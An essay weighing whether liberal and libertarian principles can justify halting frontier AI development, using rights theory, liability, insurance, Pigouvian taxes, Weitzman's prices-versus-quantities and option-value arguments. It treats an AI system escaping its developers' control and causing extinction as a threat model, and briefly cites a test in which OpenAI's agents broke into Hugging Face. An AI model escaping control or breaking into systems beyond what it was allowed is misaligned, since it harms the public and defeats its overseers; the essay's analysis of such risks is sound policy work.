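Murray Rothbard, an economist and the leading figure among anarchist libertarians, thought that risk alone could never justify force. In *The Right to Self-Defense*, a book chapter republished by the Mises Institute, he requires that a threat be "palpable, immediate, and direct" and that the aggressor show it by an overt act. Without these limits, he says, people can excuse any tyranny. American supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s defended it as protection against the crimes that drinkers might commit. By the same reasoning, the state could make everyone take vitamins, since people who go without them become irritable and may then commit more crimes.

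Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, argues that someone who shoots a stranger for frowning at him is an aggressor, however sincere his fear, but that he may shoot first in self-defence if the stranger points a gun at him. When it isn't clear whether a person is committing aggression, Rothbard thinks the courts should do nothing. He acknowledges that this leaves people exposed to some dangers, but replies that the law can only shift risk, not reduce it overall. Requiring people to wait for an attack puts them in more danger from attackers but less from nervous neighbours.

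He is right about the nervous neighbours, but the general claim is hard to believe. It rests on his view that risk is subjective and that nobody can add up different people's risks. But anyone can count deaths, and a law against drunk driving can reduce them without causing as many elsewhere.

The comparison with Prohibition fits only some of the fears about AI. Alcohol leads to a crime only if the drinker chooses to commit one, and Rothbard would punish the drinker. The fear that terrorists will misuse an AI model is similar. But if a system escapes its developers' control, there is no criminal to blame, and the developers are more like someone who keeps a tiger in a flat. Rothbard held people strictly liable for accidents once they had happened, even a man who hit a bystander while shooting in self-defence. By that standard, a company whose system killed everyone would have committed aggression,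 but nobody could rightly have stopped it beforehand, and nobody would survive to hold it liable.

Warren defends a similar line. He distinguishes an armed robber breaking into a house from a group of known robbers meeting for pizza. The group makes a robbery more likely by meeting, but it attacks no one. However, he acknowledges that natural-rights theorists disagree about imminent catastrophes, and gives the example of a "Professor Evil" who builds a machine that would destroy reality at the press of a button. Nozick also left open whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

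Even if such an exception exists, it may not help with AI, because by the time a catastrophe is imminent, it could be too late to act. A bystander can see Professor Evil reach for the button, but AI developers may not know which training run will produce a dangerous system, so the first overt sign could come from a system they can no longer switch off. A follower of Rothbard would answer that people can say this about any distant threat, and that governments often have. Both points seem logically correct to me, so the argument has to turn to how large the danger is and how strong the evidence for it is.

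### Rights that would forbid a bonfire

Railton (1985) argues in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that natural rights of the kind John Locke defended, though associated with laissez-faire, would restrict too much when applied to pollution, including a good deal of what Locke's followers regard as a person's own business. These rights may also be too lax about unwanted risks that never lead to damage. Railton thinks this laxity should especially trouble anyone who bases rights on respect for persons. Someone who points a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged him even if the chamber is empty.

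In *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel points out that if people's rights over their own bodies were equally strong against every intrusion, nobody could light a fire without the consent of everyone it might affect. Elsewhere he makes the same point about minor noise and trivial risks. He would permit small infringements that bring enough social benefit. Mulkeen, as reported in a Mises Institute column, objects that this makes rights less important than social utility, which is what defenders of rights wanted to avoid. Even if Sobel is right, his solution justifies bonfires and ordinary driving much more easily than it justifies imposing a serious risk of death.

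Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who developed Mill's harm principle in detail, told legislators in *Harm to Others* (1984) to weigh the probability of a harm, its gravity, and the value of the conduct to the actor and to other people. The graver the harm, the less likely it needs to be before the state may step in. It is also reasonable to accept more risk when the conduct is more valuable, so an ambulance driver may drive at a speed for which a joyrider would be prosecuted.

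Feinberg's method explains why society treats trains and Russian roulette differently. But he gave no numbers, and his method leaves legislators to judge what other people's activities are worth, which many liberals would not trust them to do. Legislators could easily overstate either the risks of an activity or its value. For example, if a halt stopped only the training of new AI models, existing models would continue to read X-rays, so the only benefits lost would be those that newer models could have added.

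### A small chance of killing everyone

Nobody could pay or receive compensation after human extinction. Nozick suggested that a person could sell, during his lifetime, the right to any compensation his death might bring, but that right would be worthless if nobody survived to pay.

A company could in theory pay everyone in advance for the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1 percent chance of extinction would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for eight billion people, which is about seven times what the world produces in a year. At one chance in a million, the company would owe each person $10, or $80 billion in total, which the largest technology companies might be able to pay. So a rule requiring advance payment, which a government might try to enforce through compulsory insurance, would still allow some risks of extinction. It would also let companies impose those risks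 on people who would rather have the safety than the money.

Consent to a risk that affects everyone is also hard to obtain. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström observed that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people for permission to risk their lives. But he accepts that the kind of informed consent doctors seek from patients doesn't work for large projects, because giving everyone a veto would stop technological progress, and anything less would impose the risk on some people who had refused it. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

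A liberal should find this only partly satisfying, because one purpose of rights is to protect individuals from majorities. If 51 percent of voters accept a risk of death, they haven't accepted it for the other 49 percent. American voters also couldn't accept it for people in Nigeria or Japan, who would die too. Fried's arrangement doesn't solve the problem either, because drivers endanger one another about equally, while a few AI companies would endanger billions of people who impose no comparable risk on them.

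Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects lack of consent as grounds for a moratorium. He argues that people already risk killing others when they drive or pass on the flu, so the existence of a risk can't settle the question by itself, and that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has conceded that consequences should decide it. He also believes that people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality if they could, and that only advanced AI could plausibly offer it.

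Decker is right that not every risk violates a right, and Nozick would have agreed. But a person can object to a one-in-ten chance of being killed by someone else, and accept a one-in-a-billion chance, without having any view about total welfare. The appeal to immortality relies on imagined consent. Warren allows hypothetical consent when the person can't be asked, as when a doctor treats a passenger who has passed out on a plane, but most people can be asked. Some would agree, and a dying patient might have excellent reasons to, but he couldn't consent for his neighbour's children. A halt would still prevent him from getting a treatment that someone else was willing to develop. Mill made the same objection on behalf of buyers of poison, and only a large enough risk to others can override it.

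The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2 percent because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own figure but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 percent (0.98 to the 35th power).

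No company could keep the total risk within a limit by itself, because its competitors' releases would add to it. Nozick noticed the same problem with small risks from many people. The total may be intolerable even if each act is tolerable, and a central authority seems necessary to decide which acts to allow. This is a better reason for a general halt than any one company's recklessness.

All these figures are guesses. Häggström says that no reliable estimates exist, and he wants developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. That requirement reverses the presumption of liberty. A reasonable compromise is to ask supporters of a halt for a credible account of how the disaster could happen, and then to expect the company, which knows most about its own system, to answer that account without having to prove that the system is safe in every respect.

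Häggström compares AI with the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Those physicists had a specific mechanism to study and could calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have no comparable theory of when a system would escape control, so they have less basis for reassurance and their critics have less basis for a precise estimate of the risk.

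Under Feinberg's approach, a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt unless the benefits were extraordinary and could not wait, but a one-in-a-billion chance would not, since many useful projects put lives at greater risk. Liberals can disagree about risks between those figures without abandoning their principles. Under Rothbard's test, a halt would be unjustified in both cases until someone committed an overt act, which seems to me the clearest reason to think the test is too narrow.

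### Repugnance and lost jobs

Many people want to stop AI for reasons unrelated to the risk of death. The magazine Compact reports that the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics began its founding document with the bioethicist Leon Kass's "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that ordinary people's gut reactions are a good starting point for ethical reflection. Kass influenced the attempt to ban human cloning in the United States two decades ago, and according to the magazine, similar arguments could support a ban on superintelligence.

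A gut reaction may lead someone to notice a danger, but the danger itself has to justify a moratorium. Disgust at what other people are building does not show that they have wronged anyone. Nozick counted fear as a reason to prohibit an act, but only if the act would cross a boundary set by someone's rights. If strong dislike were enough to justify a ban, a majority could also ban unpopular religions.

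Protecting jobs fails as a justification for a different reason. Losing a job is a real harm, but Mill denied that every harm gives its victim a claim to protection. Someone who wins a post by competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, but they have no right to stop him unless he used fraud, treachery or force. In Rothbard's example, a man sells razor blades until a rival brings out a better one. The first seller has a right to his property, but not to its market value, which depends on what customers choose to pay.

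Häggström also argues that companies need democratic approval because AI will disrupt the labour market even if nobody dies. The liberal objection applies to this part of his argument about consent. On the liberal view, the inventors of the power loom did not need the weavers' permission, although the weavers suffered badly. A government could help displaced workers with money or training without stopping the technology.

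Mill's position, however, depends on the factual assumption that open competition serves the general interest. That was his reason for thinking society should tolerate the losses of disappointed competitors. Compact notes that some AI leaders expect the technology to create a "permanent underclass". If most people permanently lost the ability to earn a living, Mill's reason for tolerating their losses would be much weaker, while Rothbard's would be unchanged.

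## Where markets and liability fail to price the risk

Someone who thinks a dangerous project violates nobody's rights can still object that the company behind it isn't paying for the danger. Most liberals accept this objection in principle, but they usually want to correct the price and leave the decision to the company. A halt is easier to defend where that correction fails.

### Taxes and bargains

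The standard account of the problem comes from the English economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Investors care about their own returns, so they put too much money into activities that hurt bystanders who cannot charge them for it. His examples include a landowner whose rabbits overrun a neighbour's farm. He proposed taxing such activities, and saw a partial model in Britain's petrol duty, which made motorists pay for wearing out the roads. He did not count business lost to a better competitor as a harm of this kind, because buyers gain whatever the old producers lose.

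In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase thought economists overestimated the advantages of regulation. He discussed a chemical works whose fumes blackened a neighbour's coconut matting, but only because the neighbour used a particular bleach. Suppose the damage comes to £100 a year, a different bleach costs £40, and stopping the fumes would cost far more. If the law allows the fumes, the matting maker switches bleach, and if it forbids them, the works pays him a little over £40 to switch. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the two sides reach the cheapest solution under either law.

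To make a private deal, people have to find one another, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps to them. Coase thought this could rule out private deals over problems such as city smoke, which affects a vast number of people, and that regulation was most likely to help in such cases. He added that regulation has its own costs, so doing nothing is often best. An AI company could not bargain with everyone it endangered or get their unanimous consent. Whether a government would do better depends on how badly it suffers from the failings liberals expect of governments.

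### A firm worth less than the harm it can do

Legal liability resembles Pigou's tax, except that courts collect the money after the harm. Liberals tend to prefer it because no official has to estimate the risk beforehand. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for defendants who cannot pay all the damages they owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

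Let *p* be the probability of an accident, *L* the harm, *y* the firm's assets, *x* the cost of its precautions and *b* its gain. Leaving aside any benefit to outsiders, the project is worthwhile only if *b* > *x* + *pL*. But the firm will go ahead whenever *b* > *x* + *py*.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is considering a project that, without precautions, has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the firm's expected liability is only $10 billion because it can't pay more than it is worth. The firm would therefore go ahead without precautions for a private gain of $50 billion, even though the project would be a net loss for society unless outsiders also gained at least $50 billion. If the possible harm were $100 trillion, society's expected loss would be ten times larger, but the firm's expected liability would not change.

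The firm will also take too little care. Suppose a precaution costs $8 billion and halves the chance of disaster. It saves society $50 billion in expected harm but the firm only $5 billion, so the firm won't pay for it.

That assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take due care, and Shavell found that this gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to take care. The firm in the example would spend the $8 billion to avoid the whole $10 billion of expected liability. But courts would have to know what due care was, which is difficult when engineers disagree about how to control a system. The firm would also pay nothing for the risk that remained, so it would go ahead even though that risk and the precaution together would cost $58 billion, more than the $50 billion gain.

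Customers will punish a company for a faulty product by leaving, but they have much less reason to leave when the victims are strangers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) therefore finds that market discipline is weakest for catastrophes that hurt bystanders. He expects founders' overconfidence and the race among AI developers to make this problem worse.

Shavell also considered requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets before doing anything dangerous. If the minimum were $10 trillion, the firm in the example would not qualify even if it were willing to pay the full $100 billion of expected harm. Criminal liability is another option, since an executive whose company can't pay may still fear prison, though probably not if he sincerely believes the project is safe.

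Taxing the firm in advance avoids much of this difficulty. The firm could afford the $100 billion tax but would drop the project, because it expects to gain only $50 billion. The weakness is that an official has to supply the 1 percent figure.

### When a limit beats a tax

If the official wrongly put the risk at 0.4 percent, the tax would be $40 billion and the project would go ahead. But the same official would presumably have allowed the project under a legal limit too. Ignorance about the danger is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer a limit to a tax. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the choice depends instead on ignorance about what it costs firms to hold back.

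A regulator who sets a tax can't be sure how firms will respond to it. If holding back costs them more than he expected, they will pay the tax and carry on, and there will be more of the dangerous activity than he intended. A limit fixes the amount, but it may force firms to give up something unexpectedly valuable. Weitzman's formula compares the two:

Δ ≈ σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

Here Δ is the advantage of a tax over a limit, so a negative Δ favours the limit. Weitzman wrote the formula for a good such as clean air. For AI, the equivalent good is restraint, meaning the dangerous development that firms forgo. C″ is the rate at which the cost of each further unit of restraint rises. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of each further unit changes, which is negative because the benefit falls. σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost.

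If σ² is 2 and C″ is 1, the formula reduces to Δ = B″ + 1. The tax is better when B″ is −0.5, since Δ is then 0.5, but the limit is better when B″ is −3, since Δ is then −2. In general, the limit is better when benefits curve more sharply than costs, as they do when damage rises steeply past some point.

Weitzman gives the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be inefficient, since some can spare them more cheaply than others. But offering a price could be disastrous if too few planes turned up. Similarly, if AI systems become uncontrollable beyond some level of ability, a tax could fail completely if one rich company was willing to pay it.

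The case for a limit rather than a tax is stronger if restraint is most expensive when it is most needed. This seems likely with AI, because a model that can do a scientist's work is worth more to its developer and is probably more dangerous. A tax has an advantage when there are many independent producers, because those who can cut back cheaply will do most of the cutting. That advantage is small for AI because only a few companies train frontier models.

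A halt sets the quantity at zero. Weitzman's formula does not show that zero is the right limit, which it would be only if even the first banned system did more expected harm than good. Weitzman also assumed that the regulator's uncertainty about costs was fairly small, which is hardly true of AI. His argument supports a firm limit above some level of danger better than it supports stopping the whole field.

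### Benefits are external too

Opponents of a halt can use the same economics. Pigou thought scientific research and invention produced the most important benefits that people fail to charge for, because competitors copy improvements and prices fall. A company that receives only part of the benefit of its research will invest too little in it.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated the share of the gains from innovation that innovators kept in American business between 1948 and 2001, and called it "minuscule". According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER summary of his work, innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the total gain. Their share starts at roughly 7 percent and then declines.

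If the firm's $50 billion in the worked example is 2.2 percent of the total gain, the project is worth about $2.3 trillion to society as a whole, far more than the $100 billion of expected harm. The chance of disaster would have to reach about 23 percent before the project did more harm than good. Even a halt that delayed these gains by two years would cost about $210 billion at 5 percent interest, twice the harm it could prevent. Anyone justifying a halt with figures like these has to explain why outsiders would gain much less from AI than from past inventions.

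They might, for two reasons. Nordhaus's estimate averages very different innovations over half a century. An AI company may also make part of its profit by taking customers from a rival, and outsiders gain little from that.

But the size of the possible harm matters more. At the earlier value of $10 million a life, a 1 percent chance of human extinction would cost about 350 times what the project is worth, so the project would be worthwhile only if that chance were below about one in 35,000. The benefits are therefore a strong reply to fears of a $10 trillion disaster, but a weak one to anyone who thinks there is a serious risk of extinction.

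### Making companies insure

Liberals may find compulsory insurance more attractive than a tax, because the insurer estimating the risk has money at stake. In the worked example, a fair premium for full cover would be $100 billion, and the firm would give up the project rather than pay it. It would not buy that cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

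Insurance can also make firms careless. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its staff, the utility has little reason to train them well. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) likewise concluded that insurance mandates tend to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken it if they can't.

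Trout thinks a well-designed mandate could work for AI. He would limit it to catastrophes and encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. He would also stop developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a larger market for AI insurance, though it did not fund his research.

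Ordinary insurance is useless against extinction, so Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which a developer would immediately pay everyone it put at risk, and would pay more the more recklessly it behaved. He considers it a form of theft to risk other people's lives without the means to pay for doing so. The scheme is closer to a Pigouvian tax than to insurance, with the proceeds going to the people in danger.

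Soares would let companies pay partly in shares of the wealth their AI might create. This is a serious loophole, because a company could raise the public's promised share of this hypothetical wealth from 90 to 91 percent and carry on as before. Someone would also have to estimate the risk, and anyone who disliked a technology could claim that its risk was high. Soares suggests using prediction markets for the estimate, but nobody could collect on a winning bet that the world would end.

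He does not expect any government to adopt the scheme. He supports an international shutdown of AI development as a last resort, but says he would prefer a world that could charge for the risk without coercion. Many libertarians would share that preference but distrust the shutdown, even as a last resort.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when supporters of the industry argued that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the law now divides the cost of an accident:

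| Part of the damage | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The plant's private insurer |
| Next $15 billion or so | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each |
| A further 5 percent surcharge, bringing the total to about $16.3 billion | The same owners |
| Anything above that | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money |

Every nuclear plant owner may have to pay for an accident at another owner's plant, so each has some reason to care how the others run theirs. A mutual insurer for AI developers could give them the same reason to care about one another's conduct. Only one pool of insurers sells the first layer of nuclear coverage, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025. No accident has yet exhausted that layer. Three Mile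 Island, the 1979 partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, cost the insurers about $71 million.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, and the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan shows why. Press estimates put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American industry's liability for a similar accident at three reactors would stop at $47.8 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, points out that capping liability does not limit the harm an accident can do.

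A liability cap can make incentives worse than having no special law. If Congress limited the liability of the firm in the worked example to $100 billion, its expected liability would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Reactor owners at least have a regulator that inspects them and can withdraw their licences. Nuclear power is also an awkward precedent for liberals who want the market to judge AI, because Congress overruled the market there. Without the cap, private investors might have refused to build reactors.

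### When no insurer will sell

Insurers are already withdrawing from some AI risks. Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication, reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking American state regulators to approve standard clauses that exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article from OECD.AI, names AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among the insurers that have sought permission for exclusions. These clauses mostly concern ordinary businesses and their chatbots, so they are not evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe.

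Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain why the risks are hard to insure. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so old claims are a poor guide to new ones. More than 80 percent of deployments rely on three model providers, and a defect in one provider's model could produce many claims at once. The group, which includes several insurers, thinks the industry could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030. For a loss of control over AI or an AI-assisted biological attack, it recommends mutual insurers, catastrophe bonds and government backing.

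Insurance cover in the billions would pay for only a tiny fraction of a $10 trillion loss. If a government demanded full cover and nobody sold it, development would stop until somebody was willing to risk the capital. This requirement has some appeal for a liberal, since no official would have to declare the technology safe. But insurers also turn down risks that are small and hard to estimate, and none could pay out $10 trillion, so the halt could easily become permanent for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous AI was.

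A government would probably not let that happen to a large industry. Trout and colleagues recall that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Congress created a federal backstop the following year. A similar backstop for AI would let development continue, but taxpayers would carry the worst of the risk. The government could charge developers for this, but then officials would again be estimating the danger.

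### Rules without a halt

Dean Ball, a policy writer who sees the state as a tragic necessity, opposes almost all AI regulation, including pauses and bans. But in *Before Leviathan Wakes* he supports rules to prevent catastrophes that people might cause by misusing AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants. He doubts that AI itself will kill everyone, and his argument does not depend on that possibility.

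His economic reason is essentially Shavell's. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, the company, which he values at $800 billion, would become insolvent after covering at most 16 cents of each dollar of harm. He also thinks such disasters are plainly worth preventing, and that defending the country against them is one of the main purposes of a state.

Ball thinks the most important reason may be political. Once AI models can serve as weapons, national-security agencies will want to control them and may try to keep the best ones for themselves. Libertarians who deny the danger will at best delay this, so he wants them to help write narrow rules now. He favours private institutions that would stand between the government and the AI companies.

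Ball is consistent in wanting rules but not a halt. The benefits lost in a halt could easily exceed the harm from a $5 trillion disaster, and he doubts the extinction scenarios that would reverse the comparison. Someone who took those scenarios seriously could accept everything he says about insolvent companies and still want development to stop.

Ball's political argument does count against some moratoria. A halt that applied to private companies but exempted government laboratories would give the state the monopoly he fears. A halt that covered both would avoid this in principle, but the government would have to enforce it against itself. Narrow rules might not restrain determined security agencies either, and he claims only that they would give sceptics of state power a "fighting chance".

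## Waiting when a mistake cannot be undone

Taxes, insurance and liability all require someone to estimate a danger, either beforehand or in court. The precautionary case for a moratorium starts from the worry that nobody can make that estimate yet, and that by the time somebody can, it may be too late to stop. People can accept this argument even if they don't believe the technology is probably dangerous, as long as they think a delay would help them find out and that the knowledge would be worth the delay.

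### Weak and strong precaution

Under weak forms of the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. For example, under the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration, a state that faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few liberals would object, since people buy fire insurance without proof that their house will burn. But someone could endorse the declaration and still deny that any moratorium was cost-effective.

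Strong forms of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. Under the UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982, an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand the harm it could do. The Wingspread statement places the burden on whoever proposes the activity, which reverses the presumption of liberty. As the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out, the strong form isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage, so it could apply to almost anything.

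The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice creates some risk, including the choice to do nothing. Applied to AI, it would forbid developers to train a powerful model, since the model might kill people, but it would also forbid the government to stop them, since a halt might delay a cure and nobody can prove that it wouldn't.

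Sunstein thinks the strong form seems useful only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. They tend to assume nature is benign, and they fear plane crashes more than heat waves because crashes come to mind more easily. Some people also exploit the principle. European farmers, a good example of Yandle's bootleggers, appealed to precaution to keep out American competitors, who relied more on genetically modified crops.

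This objection defeats the strong form as a general rule, but it doesn't show that the risks of acting and of waiting are equal in any particular case. Sunstein himself accepts that it can make sense to spend money guarding against an unlikely disaster. So a defender of precaution needs a way to tell which risks deserve extra weight.

### The least bad worst case

Sunstein proposed a narrower rule in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He thought regulators should take special precautions against an activity if its worst outcome would be catastrophic, even when they could not reliably estimate the probability of that outcome. He thought they should still consider what the precautions would cost and whether the precautions might themselves cause a catastrophe. One of his reasons for the rule was that politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs and much later benefits.

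In the same year the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a stricter test in *A Core Precautionary Principle*. It uses a rule called maximin, under which people compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed maximin would refuse to cross a road to collect a million dollars, because a car might hit him. Gardiner therefore limited the rule to certain cases, using conditions he took from John Rawls:

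- People have little reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- The riskier options have outcomes that people could hardly accept.
- People care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so nobody could justify a halt by inventing a monster.

Frontier AI plausibly meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, but the condition about gains is much harder to meet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and people who have those diseases will care a great deal about that gain. A short moratorium comes closer to meeting the condition than a ban does, because most people would still get the benefits later. The halt must also have a tolerable worst case, so maximin no longer clearly favours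 a halt that might let a dictatorship build the same system first.

Sunstein replied that Gardiner's conditions make the rule almost trivial, since anyone would remove a danger of catastrophe if they had to give up almost nothing to do it. The rule can still be useful against people who demand proof before taking precautions, even ones that sacrifice little. But it can't settle cases in which both the danger and the benefits are large, which may well include AI.

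### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible choice should meet a higher standard than a reversible one. Arrow and Fisher considered a natural area that people could develop now or later. Once developed, the area can't be restored, but people who wait can still develop it when they know more about what it is worth. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, called option value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

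Suppose a new technology has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. It is worth 100 if safe and −1,000 if dangerous, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. A moratorium would give researchers time to investigate, but the delay would reduce the value of a safe technology to 90.

| Choice | If safe (95%) | If dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
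| Wait, learn the truth, and go ahead only if safe | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and go ahead anyway | 90 | −1,000 | 35.5 |

Going ahead now has an expected value of 45, so a simple cost-benefit test would approve it. But waiting is worth almost twice as much if researchers are sure to discover the truth. If their chance of discovering it is only *q*, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50*q*, which exceeds 45 when *q* is above 19 percent. So a halt can be worthwhile even if researchers probably won't discover the truth, though enforcement costs and the risk that the halt becomes permanent would raise the threshold.

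The result depends on the mistake being irreversible. If people could withdraw a dangerous technology after it had done only 100 of damage, going ahead would be worth 90, and waiting would be worth less than that even with perfect knowledge, so they should try the technology and see what happens. This is Wildavsky's case for trial and error, and it is right for most products.

The initial chance of danger also matters. With these payoffs, going ahead now has a negative expected value if that chance is above about 9 percent. A moratorium is then better than a ban if there is any chance of learning whether the technology is dangerous. But a supporter who puts the chance of danger at 10 percent should admit that the moratorium would end only if the research succeeded.

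Besides finding out whether the technology is safe, researchers could spend the time making it safer. In the example, reducing the risk from 5 percent to 4.1 percent would make up for the delay, even if nobody could tell whether the finished technology was dangerous.

Governments can also keep their options open without a moratorium. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build up their capacity to govern AI now, before they know how much of it they will need. Governments that regulate too early may lock in bad rules, but if they wait too long they may lose their chance. Building capacity restricts private citizens much less than a moratorium does. But it keeps the choice open only if officials would notice the danger and act on it before the technology could no longer be withdrawn.

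### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might cause a disaster. Each sector decides when to switch to the technology. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't go back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that the chatbots harmed learning.

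Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance would fall to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. The sectors in which a disaster would do least damage should switch to the new technology first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

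In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should take longer to spread. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes an irreversible disaster worse. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because most of the gains lie further in the future. However, their equations imply that the first sectors should switch sooner when growth is faster, after about 9 years instead of about 18, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old.

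Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The government could tax each sector according to the harm it might do. It could also bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a certain date and let the others decide for themselves. A bookshop might then use AI to answer customers while a power company still could not use it to run the grid. The model does not cover development, so it supports a moratorium on particular uses better than a halt on development.

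It also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. His model has two periods, and the more people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best amount of early use for optimists, who would adopt AI even without learning more about it, and for pessimists, who would not.

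| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI later | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Everyone should adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should not change |

Suppose that AI's possible harm is five times its benefit. Someone who could not learn from using it whether it was harmful should adopt it only if the chance of harm was below 20 percent. Now suppose they could find out by using it for one period and then withdraw it if necessary. If they valued the second period 90 percent as much as the first, they should try it at any chance of harm up to about 32 percent. Above 20 percent, they would expect a loss in the first period, but they would then know whether to continue.

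Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, reports his conclusion that the argument for pausing depends on what people could learn about the harms while the pause lasted. He doubts that researchers can measure misinformation, disruption to schools or lost jobs before people use AI widely. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

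That is good advice for the harms he has in mind, most of which societies have faced before in other forms. It doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. People have to learn about such dangers before a technology is in full use, for example from the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How much risk growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to become richer. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 percent of annual consumption. This is less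 than the 10 percent gain, so by this calculation people should start using the AI.

As they grow richer, another 10 percent of consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on their risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

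| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with the start | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

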